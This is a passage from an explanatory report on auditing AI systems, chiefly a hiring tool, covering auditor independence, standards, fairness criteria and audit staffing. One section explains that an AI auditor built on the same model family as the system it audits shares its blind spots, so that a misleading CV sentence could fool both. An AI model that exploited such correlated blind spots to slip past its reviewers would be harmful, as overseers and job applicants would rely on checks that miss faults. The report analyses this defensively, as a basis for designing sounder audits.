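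SB 813 thus allows the assessed party to pay the auditor, but not to pay for a good result. This is a reasonable minimum, since a ban on all payment by auditees would require another source of money. But none of these clauses takes the choice of auditor away from the auditee or requires random re-checks, so an auditor can still hope to be rehired for a favourable report. Only the EU's clause limits years of service, and its limit is more than three times as long as the one that failed to prevent false reports in Gujarat. Illinois leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

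### AI auditors with the same blind spots

All these clauses concern people and money, but an auditor with no financial tie to the vendor can still make the same mistakes as the vendor's system. Suppose the hiring tool runs on a commercial language model, and the audit firm reviews its decisions with an AI agent built on the same model. A misleading sentence in a CV that fools the tool will probably fool the agent too.

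*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | Who could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | The system, which gives its own account |
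| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody can change a record unnoticed after signing, because an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays | No AI component, and anyone can repeat the key checks | Not even the provider can invent records unnoticed, because secure hardware attests which code produced them |

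The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor would still receive a 0 if they used the audited company's own model to analyze the system's description of itself.

The argument for the middle axis rests on the probability that the auditee and the auditor both miss a fault. If the auditee misses it with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the auditor with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

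P(both miss) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>))

Suppose an auditor and the model it audits each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0 and both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. For an auditor from the same model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the misses share a cause with the audited model's. That makes ρ about 0.89, so both miss 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.09 ≈ 9% of faults.

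The auditee misses 100 of 1,000 faults. An unrelated auditor would catch 90 of those, but one from the same family would catch only about 10. Adding more auditors from that family hardly helps, because in this model they all miss the same 90.

An auditor built on another company's model does better, but by less than expected. In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, the joint miss rate would be 4.9%, and the auditor would catch about half of the 100 missed faults. The top grade therefore requires checks that don't depend on a learned model, such as a fixed calculation of the impact ratio.

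The 90% figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for audits. The claim about extra reviewers is also uncertain, because it assumes that some faults are invisible to a whole model family. If some faults are just harder to spot than others, a large panel does much better. With the correlation from the study of AI judges, nine reviewers would all miss 4.6% of faults under the first assumption and 0.9% under the second.

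With Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumed numbers, the choice of model would matter more than who pays the auditor. An internal team with a different model and attested records finds and reports at least 52% of missed faults in every class they consider. An outside firm that uses the auditee's model family finds and reports only 9% in its worst class, even with tamper-evident logs. But they assume that an auditor paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds, which looks high compared with the Gujarat results. There, 44% of the repeat readings at control plants broke the standard, but only about 16% of the readings from auditors paid by the plants did, so those auditors were reporting roughly a third of the violations.

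The scheme is still useful as a set of questions to ask a prospective auditor, especially if the auditor publishes all three grades. A low overall grade can result from a weak payment arrangement or from worthless logs, which require different remedies. A high evidence grade does not show that the evidence is complete, since a correctly signed log may cover only half the applicants. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

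### When a public body should do the audit

In Gujarat, private firms took the readings even after the reform, but governments can also do audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see when governments do so. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

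Public bodies were more involved in audits where the information was sensitive, a company's claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, officials help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are relatively harmless and too numerous for officials to audit this way, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while officials supervise them.

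Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. The government first judges how critical the audit is by its sensitivity, cost of verification, uncertainty and possible harm. It then asks who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could build them, given the number of audits. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers. For a critical audit, it picks a public body or an auditor appointed by one.

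For frontier developers, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern severe risks and need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could examine governance and most security arrangements, and run tests that need only inputs and outputs. By the same reasoning, a private auditor would probably audit the hiring tool. Unfair rankings can do real harm, but there are many tools to audit, the calculations take few resources and the records contain no state secrets.

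Direct auditing takes a lot of staff. The American authorities had about 1,800 people for aircraft audits and 1,200 for medical devices. Scaled to the 2024 revenue of the American AI industry, those numbers become 600–900 and 100–200. Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditors, though they call the estimate rough.

Their comparison describes who does audits but doesn't measure how well the audits work, so a common arrangement may still be a bad one. The regime for financial securities had only about 30 public staff, and Duflo and colleagues cite evidence of bias in the ratings that private agencies gave to such products. At one agency, an internal monitoring team judged the products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The nine cases are better evidence of where independence is most needed than of whether a public body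 will provide it.

### Who the government's evaluators answer to

Recent events in the United States show why public ownership is not enough. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, evaluates the safety of new AI models. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

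The centre was already in a weak position. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

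The evidence for the new reporting line comes from anonymous officials, and neither story gives an example of a changed finding. But readers of the centre's next evaluation could not tell whether political staff had influenced it. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the centre could still get the top grade for control, because the AI companies neither appoint nor pay it. The scale doesn't measure pressure from a government with its own interest in the result. In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology.

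The case also weakens two assumptions behind public auditing. Stein and colleagues attribute the independence of public bodies to public scrutiny, but the public can hardly scrutinise a body that keeps its results private. They also assume that public bodies can build enough capacity. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each evaluator costs $200,000 including overheads, that budget pays for 50 evaluators and leaves nothing for computing.

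A public evaluator therefore needs safeguards against the government, much as a private auditor needs them against the client. The law could give the evaluator's director a fixed term, set its budget for several years and require it to publish results by a deadline. The law could also let an outside body repeat a random sample of the evaluator's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

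## Choosing the standard to audit against

An independent auditor still needs criteria to compare the evidence with, and the available standards cover different things. The vendor of the hiring tool might show an employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which concerns how the vendor manages AI; a SOC 2 report, which concerns its controls over information systems; and an AIUC-1 certificate, which concerns the behaviour of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The employer could have all three and still not know whether the tool treats men and women equally.

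| Standard | What it governs | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published in December 2023; accredited certification available |
| European harmonised standards | High-risk systems and their providers under the EU AI Act | In preparation |
| IEEE certification criteria | Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy of AI systems | Published |
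| AIUC-1 | The behaviour of AI agents and the safeguards around them | In use, with quarterly updates |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 17000 series | Certifiers, testing laboratories and accreditation bodies in any field | In force |
| ISAE 3000 | How a practitioner conducts an assurance engagement | In force |
| SOC 2 | An accountant's examination of a service provider's controls | In use; criteria under revision |
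| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing binding; it is voluntary guidance on managing risk | Published in January 2023; no certification |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. The auditor checks whether the vendor has an AI policy, assigns responsibility for carrying it out, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the vendor must state in writing which ones it applies and justify any it leaves out.

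The auditor reads these documents and then samples records to see whether the vendor follows them. If the vendor's procedure requires a bias review before each release, for example, the auditor might pick four releases and ask for their reviews. If one is missing, the vendor has broken its own procedure, even if the tool is fair. If all four exist and each reports an impact ratio of 0.6, the auditor may have no grounds to object, because the vendor sets its own risk criteria and may have decided that 0.6 was acceptable.

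The certificate names the organisation, the standard and the activities covered. It usually lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. It gives no figure for any system's accuracy or fairness. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, warns that an organisation with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased hiring model, and that a management-system audit will not catch it. This is slightly overstated, because an auditor who reads the bias reviews may notice the figures, but the certificate doesn't depend on them. An employer should also ask for the scope and the statement of controls, because a certificate that covers one product team can look like a certificate for the whole company.

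ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for certification bodies, such as what the audit team must know. BSI, Britain's national standards body, said that "hundreds" of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them were AI developers, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*. BSI sells certification itself, so it gains if buyers come to distrust those firms. The new standard doesn't cover most of them, because it doesn't apply to firms that sell bias tests without certifying management systems.

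Certification began before these rules existed. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 came out ten months after that first accreditation, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier's accreditation now covers it.

Other standards in the ISO/IEC 17000 series cover accreditation bodies, testing laboratories and certifiers of products. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, ANAB examines the certifier and the certifier examines the vendor's management system, but neither has to measure the hiring tool's rankings.

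### ISAE 3000 and SOC 2

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It defines five roles, and one organisation can fill several. For the hiring tool, the vendor is responsible for the system, a statistics firm might calculate the impact ratios, an employer commissions the work, the auditor (the "practitioner") gives an opinion, and other employers rely on that opinion. The practitioner must be independent and competent and must gather enough evidence. ISAE 3000 contains no criteria for AI, so the same rules apply to an opinion on a hiring tool and one on a company's carbon emissions.

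SOC 2 is the best-known American use of this approach. Accountants carry out SOC 2 examinations under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which Brown considers equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, by an AICPA writer, explains that the reports cover controls over a system's security, availability and processing integrity, and over the confidentiality and privacy of its information. For the hiring tool, the accountant might check who can change the ranking code and whether anyone approved the changes. The term "processing integrity" can mislead a buyer, because it refers only to whether the system processes data completely and accurately for its intended purpose, so a tool that calculates a biased score exactly as designed could pass.

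The AICPA is revising both sets of criteria behind SOC 2. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft of the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use to assess controls (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the system in a report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new Trust Services Criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Until the AICPA adopts the changes, a SOC 2 report may contain little about the vendor's model.

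### Standards for the system itself

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This will matter most for the many providers who are allowed to assess their own systems. The standards are not finished, so an audit commissioned now cannot use them, and it is too early to tell whether they will contain thresholds an auditor can test. A long contract could allow the auditor to switch to them once they are available.

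IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a certification programme with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The criteria apply to a particular system, so they are more relevant to the employer's question than ISO/IEC 42001 is. But the meaning of an IEEE certificate depends on which criteria the assessor applied and which version of the tool they assessed.

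AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for them. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors and holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says the testing uses thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents and takes place at least every quarter.

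In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because an accountant can establish that the vendor controls who changes an agent, and the technical tests show what the agent does when someone tries to make it misbehave.

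With the quarterly retests, customers wait at most about three months for a new result after the vendor changes its agent, instead of up to a year. But AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so an agent that passes in January and fails in April may have become worse or faced harder tests. Each report should therefore give the versions of both the agent and the standard. Buyers should also ask how soon they will hear about a failed retest.

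AIUC has more roles than any single body in the ISO/IEC system. It maintains the standard and accredits the auditors. According to Schellman, one of the audit firms, AIUC also runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects other evidence. AIUC loses money when an agent it insures causes damage, which gives it a reason to test strictly. But a lenient test would bring in more customers for both certificates and insurance. Some of the audited companies also influence the requirements. KPMG announced that it had obtained a certificate for its own AI system and would join the consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1.

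Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering promising but adds that better methods alone cannot make the results credible, because the assessors must also be expert, independent and accountable. The point is sound, though Desai's company sells such assessments. Adversarial scenarios are good evidence of how an agent handles attacks and rare situations, but a claim that the hiring tool ranks fairly requires selection rates for ordinary applicants.

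### Turning "assess fairness" into a criterion

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is a common starting point. It lists desirable outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A vendor that ran one comparison, found an impact ratio of 0.5 and recorded it would have achieved this outcome, and an auditor could only confirm that the record exists.

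NIST left out thresholds deliberately, because it wrote voluntary guidance for organisations of every kind. Richard Jackson, who leads AI assurance at the accounting firm EY, told Journal of Accountancy that auditors have to supplement such frameworks, since an AI that books holidays and one that helps with heart surgery need very different precision. In the same article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first works out its AI risks and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. This is practical, but a vendor that never thought about disabled applicants will probably get an audit that doesn't cover them.

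An employer that wants a hiring tool audited for fairness should write the criterion itself or adopt one from a regulator. The criterion needs to include at least a metric, a population, a threshold and a list of evidence.

| Element | Choice for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Metric | The impact ratio, counting applicants as selected if they appear on the first page of the recruiter's screen |
| Population | All men and women who applied for warehouse jobs between January and June 2026 and whom version 4.2 of the tool ranked |
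| Threshold | At least 0.8 |
| Evidence | The vendor's ranking logs, checked against the employer's own list of applicants, and the sex that applicants reported |

The choice of population can decide the result. Suppose the tool ranked applicants for office jobs and warehouse jobs as follows.

| Jobs | Men on the first page | Women on the first page | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.0 |
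| Warehouse | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,500 (26.7%) | 320 of 1,200 (26.7%) | 1.0 |

A criterion that covers all applicants together would give the tool a perfect score, even though women who applied for warehouse jobs were half as likely as men to reach the first page. Relying only on the vendor's logs could also hide a disparity, because any applicants missing from the logs would be missing from the ratio.

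Before the audit starts, the criterion can be checked against ISAE 3000, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This one is relevant because recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. It is reliable because a second auditor can recalculate the ratio, and neutral because the vendor didn't write it. But it is incomplete as a test of fairness because it covers only sex. The employer should add criteria for race, age and disability, or describe the audit as one of sex bias only. It should also decide in advance how many applicants a group needs before its ratio counts, and what the auditor reports if a group is too small.

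### How few published audits use a standard

Researchers who design audits rarely start from an established standard. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents to find the 58 in their review of system-wide audits. Those 58 contained more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards and software plug-ins, and covered 33 qualities such as robustness, transparency and trust. At most two of the 58 documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

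Two audits of the same tool could therefore both find it "trustworthy" using entirely different criteria. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors train in a specific quality standard and test the whole system against it.

The review is weaker evidence about commercial practice. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying one, and the searches, mostly of academic databases, ended in November 2024, when ISO/IEC 42001 was less than a year old. The review also excluded ISO and IEEE standards themselves. Accounting and certification firms may well use standards more often, but the methods they can borrow from research are still not compatible with one another.

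### Audits that comply with a standard and miss its purpose

Even a shared standard may not improve audits much. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not. A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a second-party assessment because the laboratory is a user.

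The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. The researchers collected five public audit reports on STRmix, a leading program that its makers say laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases. They listed every "shall" requirement for laboratories in the standard, read each one as permissively as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five audits complied on that reading. The researchers then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve and compared the audits with those goals.

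| Feature of the standard | What laboratories did |
|---|---|
| They must "address" accuracy and error rates, but need not state what is acceptable | Maryland's laboratory found that up to 16% of true matches were missed and concluded that the software performed "as expected" |
| Accuracy and the analyst's input are separate requirements | Two laboratories tested accuracy using the true number of people in a DNA mixture, which an analyst has to estimate in real cases |
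| Studies must be "sufficient", with no definition or minimum | Maryland's laboratory tested whether repeated runs agreed on one sample, and New York City's on eight |
| "Limitations" has no definition, and laboratories need not specify any | None of the five audits used the failures it found to rule out any type of DNA sample |
| Most requirements don't specify who must do the work | The software's developer appears to have carried out some of the testing, or all of it |

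Because the requirements on accuracy and input are separate, a laboratory can meet both without measuring how often wrong input produces a wrong answer. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of these errors led the software to miss a true contributor. A laboratory that gives the software the correct number in its accuracy test will not see such failures. It can then meet the input requirement by changing the number in a separate test and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls.

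Missing limits matter because judges use limits to decide whether to admit evidence. Federal courts have excluded results for samples outside the range that a laboratory had tested. In another case, a court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A weak standard can therefore make a weak audit more persuasive.

The study shows what ASB 018 allows, but not what laboratories usually do under it. Only Maryland's report claims compliance, and three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly. The study also covers only five reports, while the researchers would expect roughly 100 to exist. Still, if audits from before 2020 can pass, the standard did not require those laboratories to change much.

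Anyone choosing a standard can apply the researchers' method to it by asking what an auditor could get away with under each requirement. A one-line memo would satisfy "The provider shall consider the effects on protected groups," but not "The provider shall calculate the impact ratio for each group, compare it with a threshold set before the test, and stop using the tool for any type of job that fails." The threshold can vary between jobs or countries. Jin and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise, in which the standard requires auditees to state what counts as acceptable performance but doesn't fix one number for everybody. The compromise is weaker if the auditee can choose an easy number, so an outsider should approve the number.

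### Existing assurance frameworks or new ones

Brown, whose company BABL AI audits algorithms, argues that the field should stop redesigning assurance and write better criteria for the existing framework. Brown's main evidence is the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission modelled the rules for these audits on ISAE 3000, and the large accounting firms could handle questions such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But criteria for how the algorithms behave were largely missing, so each firm developed its own. Accounting bodies take a similar position. According to NYSSCPA (2025), New York's society of accountants, a report by CPA Canada and the AICPA said accountants could rely on their existing standards and should help write the criteria for AI.

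Both have a commercial interest, since reusing the framework favours firms that already know it, and BABL AI also lobbied the Commission to adopt it. But the argument is persuasive for the parts of an audit that have little to do with AI. Rules on what counts as evidence, how to word an opinion and how a firm checks its own work took decades to develop, and writing separate rules for every new AI law would make reports harder to compare.

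The case for new frameworks is stronger where AI differs from what accountants usually examine. Last year's accounts stay the same, whereas a language model can give two answers to the same question and the vendor can replace it next week. Brown accepts that nobody has settled how many outputs an auditor must sample or how large an error must be to count as material. Davis and colleagues go further and call for dedicated methods for faults that a test of the model alone would miss because they arise when components, people and other systems interact.

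Two of the findings above suggest that new criteria are not enough. First, under ISAE 3000, criteria from a recognised body are presumed suitable. ASB 018 came from such a body through a formal process that required openness, balance and consensus, yet its wording let weak audits pass. Auditors should therefore check a recognised standard as carefully as one that a client wrote. Second, new criteria don't change who chooses and pays the auditor. ISAE 3000 allows the audited company to do both, and that arrangement produced false reports in Gujarat even though the pollution limits were clear.

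The most sensible course is to keep the existing rules for conducting an engagement but change the criteria, the timing and the appointment of the auditor. The AICPA and AIUC offering changes the criteria and the timing. An employer could change all three for the hiring tool by appointing an auditor to give an opinion on the warehouse criterion under ISAE 3000 and recalculate the ratio from fresh logs every quarter. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would then be useful evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for acting on a bad result.

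## Finding a qualified audit team

Once the employer buying the hiring tool has written its criterion for warehouse jobs, it needs people who can apply that criterion. This means obtaining the right records, calculating the impact ratio, judging whether the result could be due to chance, and writing an opinion that holds up if the vendor challenges it. Very few people can do all of this well.

### The skills one audit needs

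An audit of the hiring tool draws on at least six skills.

| Skill | What the auditor uses it for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning testing | Establishing which version ranked the applicants, and whether the same application gets the same rank twice | The team tests a version that recruiters no longer use |
| Statistics | Judging whether a gap between groups could be chance | The team fails the tool because only 2 of 20 applicants over 60 reached the first page, although two more would have closed the gap |
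| Law | Deciding which groups the criteria must cover and which personal data the team may process | The team collects health records that it has no right to hold |
| Audit practice | Sampling records, questioning staff, documenting evidence and wording the opinion | Nobody can later show which evidence supports a finding |
| Knowledge of recruitment | Understanding how recruiters use the ranking | The team compares average scores and misses the effect of the first page |
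| Security | Checking who could have altered the logs, and protecting applicants' data | The team relies on logs that somebody has edited |

Knowledge of the field is easy to underrate because it produces no code or calculations. Without medical knowledge, the Michigan researchers might never have questioned Epic's definition of sepsis.

The skills also come from different careers. Accountants spend years learning to sample records and doubt explanations, while machine-learning engineers spend years writing and debugging tests. Brown writes that the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, and that firms with that training are often poorly placed to do the testing. Brown's company sells assurance training and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the DNA laboratories in the previous section had a similar problem. Their audits left out basic questions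 about error even though the laboratories employed forensic specialists.

A team with all six skills may still be incomplete. Global Partners Digital, a human-rights organisation, told the NTIA that audit teams should also include social scientists and members of the affected communities. A blind applicant might know, for example, that the vendor's application form stops working with a screen reader. Auditors would not find this in the ranking logs, because people who cannot submit the form never appear in them.

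### A team for a mid-sized audit

The following team would be plausible for an eight-week audit of one tool, covering three types of job, a year of applicants and the vendor's controls against bias. The day counts are rough estimates and could easily double if the vendor has poor records.

| Role | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | 20 | Scope, interviews, review of controls, opinion |
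| Machine-learning tester | 18 | Versions, repeat runs, reconstruction of past rankings |
| Statistician | 12 | Impact ratios, small groups, missing data |
| Recruitment specialist | 6 | How recruiters use the tool, which outcomes matter |
| Security engineer | 6 | Integrity of the logs, safe handling of data |
| Employment lawyer | 5 | Protected groups, data protection, wording of the criteria |
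| Reviewer from outside the team | 3 | Challenge to the evidence and the draft opinion |

The total is 70 days, or €70,000 if a day costs €1,000 on average. At that rate, a bid of €20,000 would pay for only 20 days.

One person can fill two of these roles. For example, many machine-learning testers know enough statistics for this audit, and the lead auditor might be a lawyer. The reviewer must have no other role, because people are poor at finding mistakes in their own reasoning. The lawyer and the recruitment specialist need only a few days each. Most of those days should come at the start, because a lawyer who joins in the seventh week may discover that the team has tested the wrong groups.

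### What the personal credentials test

Several organisations certify individual auditors or people in related jobs.

| Credential | Who can obtain it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors | People who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques |
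| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | Anyone who passes the exam | How AI works, which laws apply, and how to govern its development and use |
| ForHumanity's auditor certifications | People who train in one of the non-profit's audit schemes | The criteria of that scheme, for example on risks to people with disabilities |
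| AI & Algorithm Auditor Certification, from BABL AI | People who complete the company's training programme | Algorithmic risk, governance, bias testing and audit methods |

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is at an earlier stage. According to Brown, in May 2026 it was developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise other providers' training. Membership of a professional association therefore doesn't show the same thing as a passed exam, and a buyer should ask what the association checked.

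Of these credentials, ISACA's is probably the best evidence of audit experience, because candidates must already hold another qualification, which usually requires several years of work. The AIGP suits people who manage AI inside a company, but it is weak evidence that they can audit another company's AI. A ForHumanity certificate is most useful when the audit follows the ForHumanity scheme that the certificate covers.

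ISACA and the IAPP both use multiple-choice exams. These exams can test whether a candidate knows what an impact ratio is, or knows that an auditor should check logs against another source, but not whether the candidate would notice 40 missing applicants in a real log. The number of certificate holders also would not show how many auditors are available for hire, because many holders work in their employers' compliance departments.

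An employer could test practical skill directly by sending each shortlisted team an invented ranking log with ten planted faults, such as a missing week, duplicate applicants, two versions of the tool mixed together, and warehouse jobs pooled with office jobs. A team that finds eight is a better choice than one that finds three, whatever certificates they hold. The trial would take each team a day or two, so the employer should pay for it. Its weakness is that the employer can only plant faults it has thought of.

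### Certified people and accredited firms

A buyer can easily confuse a personal certificate with a firm's accreditation. A firm might advertise its one certified employee but send uncertified colleagues to do the work, and a firm accredited to certify management systems may never have measured an impact ratio.

The contract should therefore name the people who will do the audit, state how many days each will spend on it, and give the employer a say over replacements. The firm matters too, because a skilled auditor who works alone has no reviewer, may have nowhere secure to keep applicants' data, and may be unable to pay for losses caused by a negligent opinion.

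Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends the kind of oversight that older professions have. An overseeing body would regularly assess members' competence against a skills framework, require continuing training, keep a public register, and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. It would also require members to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable cover. The paper suggests that members' contracts with clients should let the body see client information, because it needs that evidence to judge complaints.

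### Whether training changes what auditors find

Certification is useful only if training changes which problems auditors find. The best-known evidence on this comes from factory audits, in which auditors check whether suppliers to international brands follow rules on matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and safety.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in 66 countries. The records came from a single auditing company and identified the members of each team. The researchers used regression to relate the number of violations in a report to the characteristics of the team that wrote it.

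Teams with less training or less experience reported fewer violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than teams that included a woman. Teams also reported fewer violations if one of their auditors had audited the same factory before, or if the factory paid for the audit.

Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, the company did not assign auditors at random. If it tended to send its best auditors to the worst factories, some of the apparent effect of training would be due to those factories having more violations to find. No one reinspected the factories to establish how many violations each had, so a trained auditor who reports twelve violations where a novice reports eight may have found four more real ones, or may have been stricter about minor problems. But a novice is more likely to overlook a blocked fire exit than to invent one, so the most natural reading is that training and experience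 help auditors find problems.

Experience in auditing and familiarity with the client had opposite effects in this study. If the same is true of algorithm audits, an employer that has the hiring tool audited every year could keep a good firm but ask it to send different auditors. The new auditors would have to learn how the tool works, which takes longer for a complicated AI system than for a factory laid out like many others.

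### How large the shortage is

Almost everyone who writes about AI audits agrees that qualified auditors are scarce, but few figures exist, and they measure different things.

The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms in the United Kingdom supplied AI assurance goods and services, but only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The 524 include companies whose main business is developing AI or general consulting, and a firm that sells monitoring software can count as a supplier without giving an independent opinion. For an employer looking for an outside auditor, 84 is a better estimate of the number of candidates, although some specialists cannot do the work and some general firms can.

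Even a perfect count of firms would not be enough to measure a shortage without a count of the audits needed. If each of the 84 specialists could complete ten audits a year, together they could complete 840. That would be more than enough if 500 employers each needed one, but it would cover only about one in six employers if a new law required an audit from each of 5,000.

Lists of accredited certification bodies show only which firms may issue accredited certificates for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, not how many auditors those firms employ or whether any of those auditors can test a model. The market is also so new that no three-year certificate issued under ANAB's first accreditation can have expired yet.

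The number of notified bodies in the EU is a poor measure of the supply of auditors for hiring tools, because the AI Act lets vendors assess their own tools. A new notified body would add capacity mainly for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. A notified body must also be designated under each law it applies, so one that assesses lifts would need a new designation before it could assess face recognition.

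Claims about the workforce are weaker still. The IAPP told the NTIA that there was a "substantial gap" between demand for responsible AI experts and the supply of people ready to do the work. Those experts include staff who implement good practice inside companies as well as, or more than, outside auditors. The IAPP also sells training and exams to people who want to fill the gap. ISACA and BABL AI have a similar interest. Software companies that oppose compulsory audits also benefit from claims of a shortage, which make the audits look premature.

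Requiring auditors to be independent reduces the supply further. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, told the European Commission that few organisations were prepared to audit the largest online platforms, and that many likely auditors had ties to the industry. Qualified auditors are hardest to find for frontier AI developers. Bramwell (2026) argues in an opinion column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Illinois law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist".

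An employer can hire statisticians, accountants and security engineers and assemble them into a team to audit an ordinary hiring tool. It is much harder to find a firm that already combines these skills, has no business with the vendor and can show a record of similar audits. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many more such firms the market needs.

### Britain's plan for a profession

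In September 2025 the British government published its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap. According to Brown, the government committed £11 million through an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and is bringing stakeholders together to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework.

This order of work is sensible, because an examiner cannot test competence before it has been defined, but it means the plan does little for anyone hiring an auditor now. A code and a framework describe what good auditors should do and know. Buyers will still need a body that checks whether a particular auditor meets that description.

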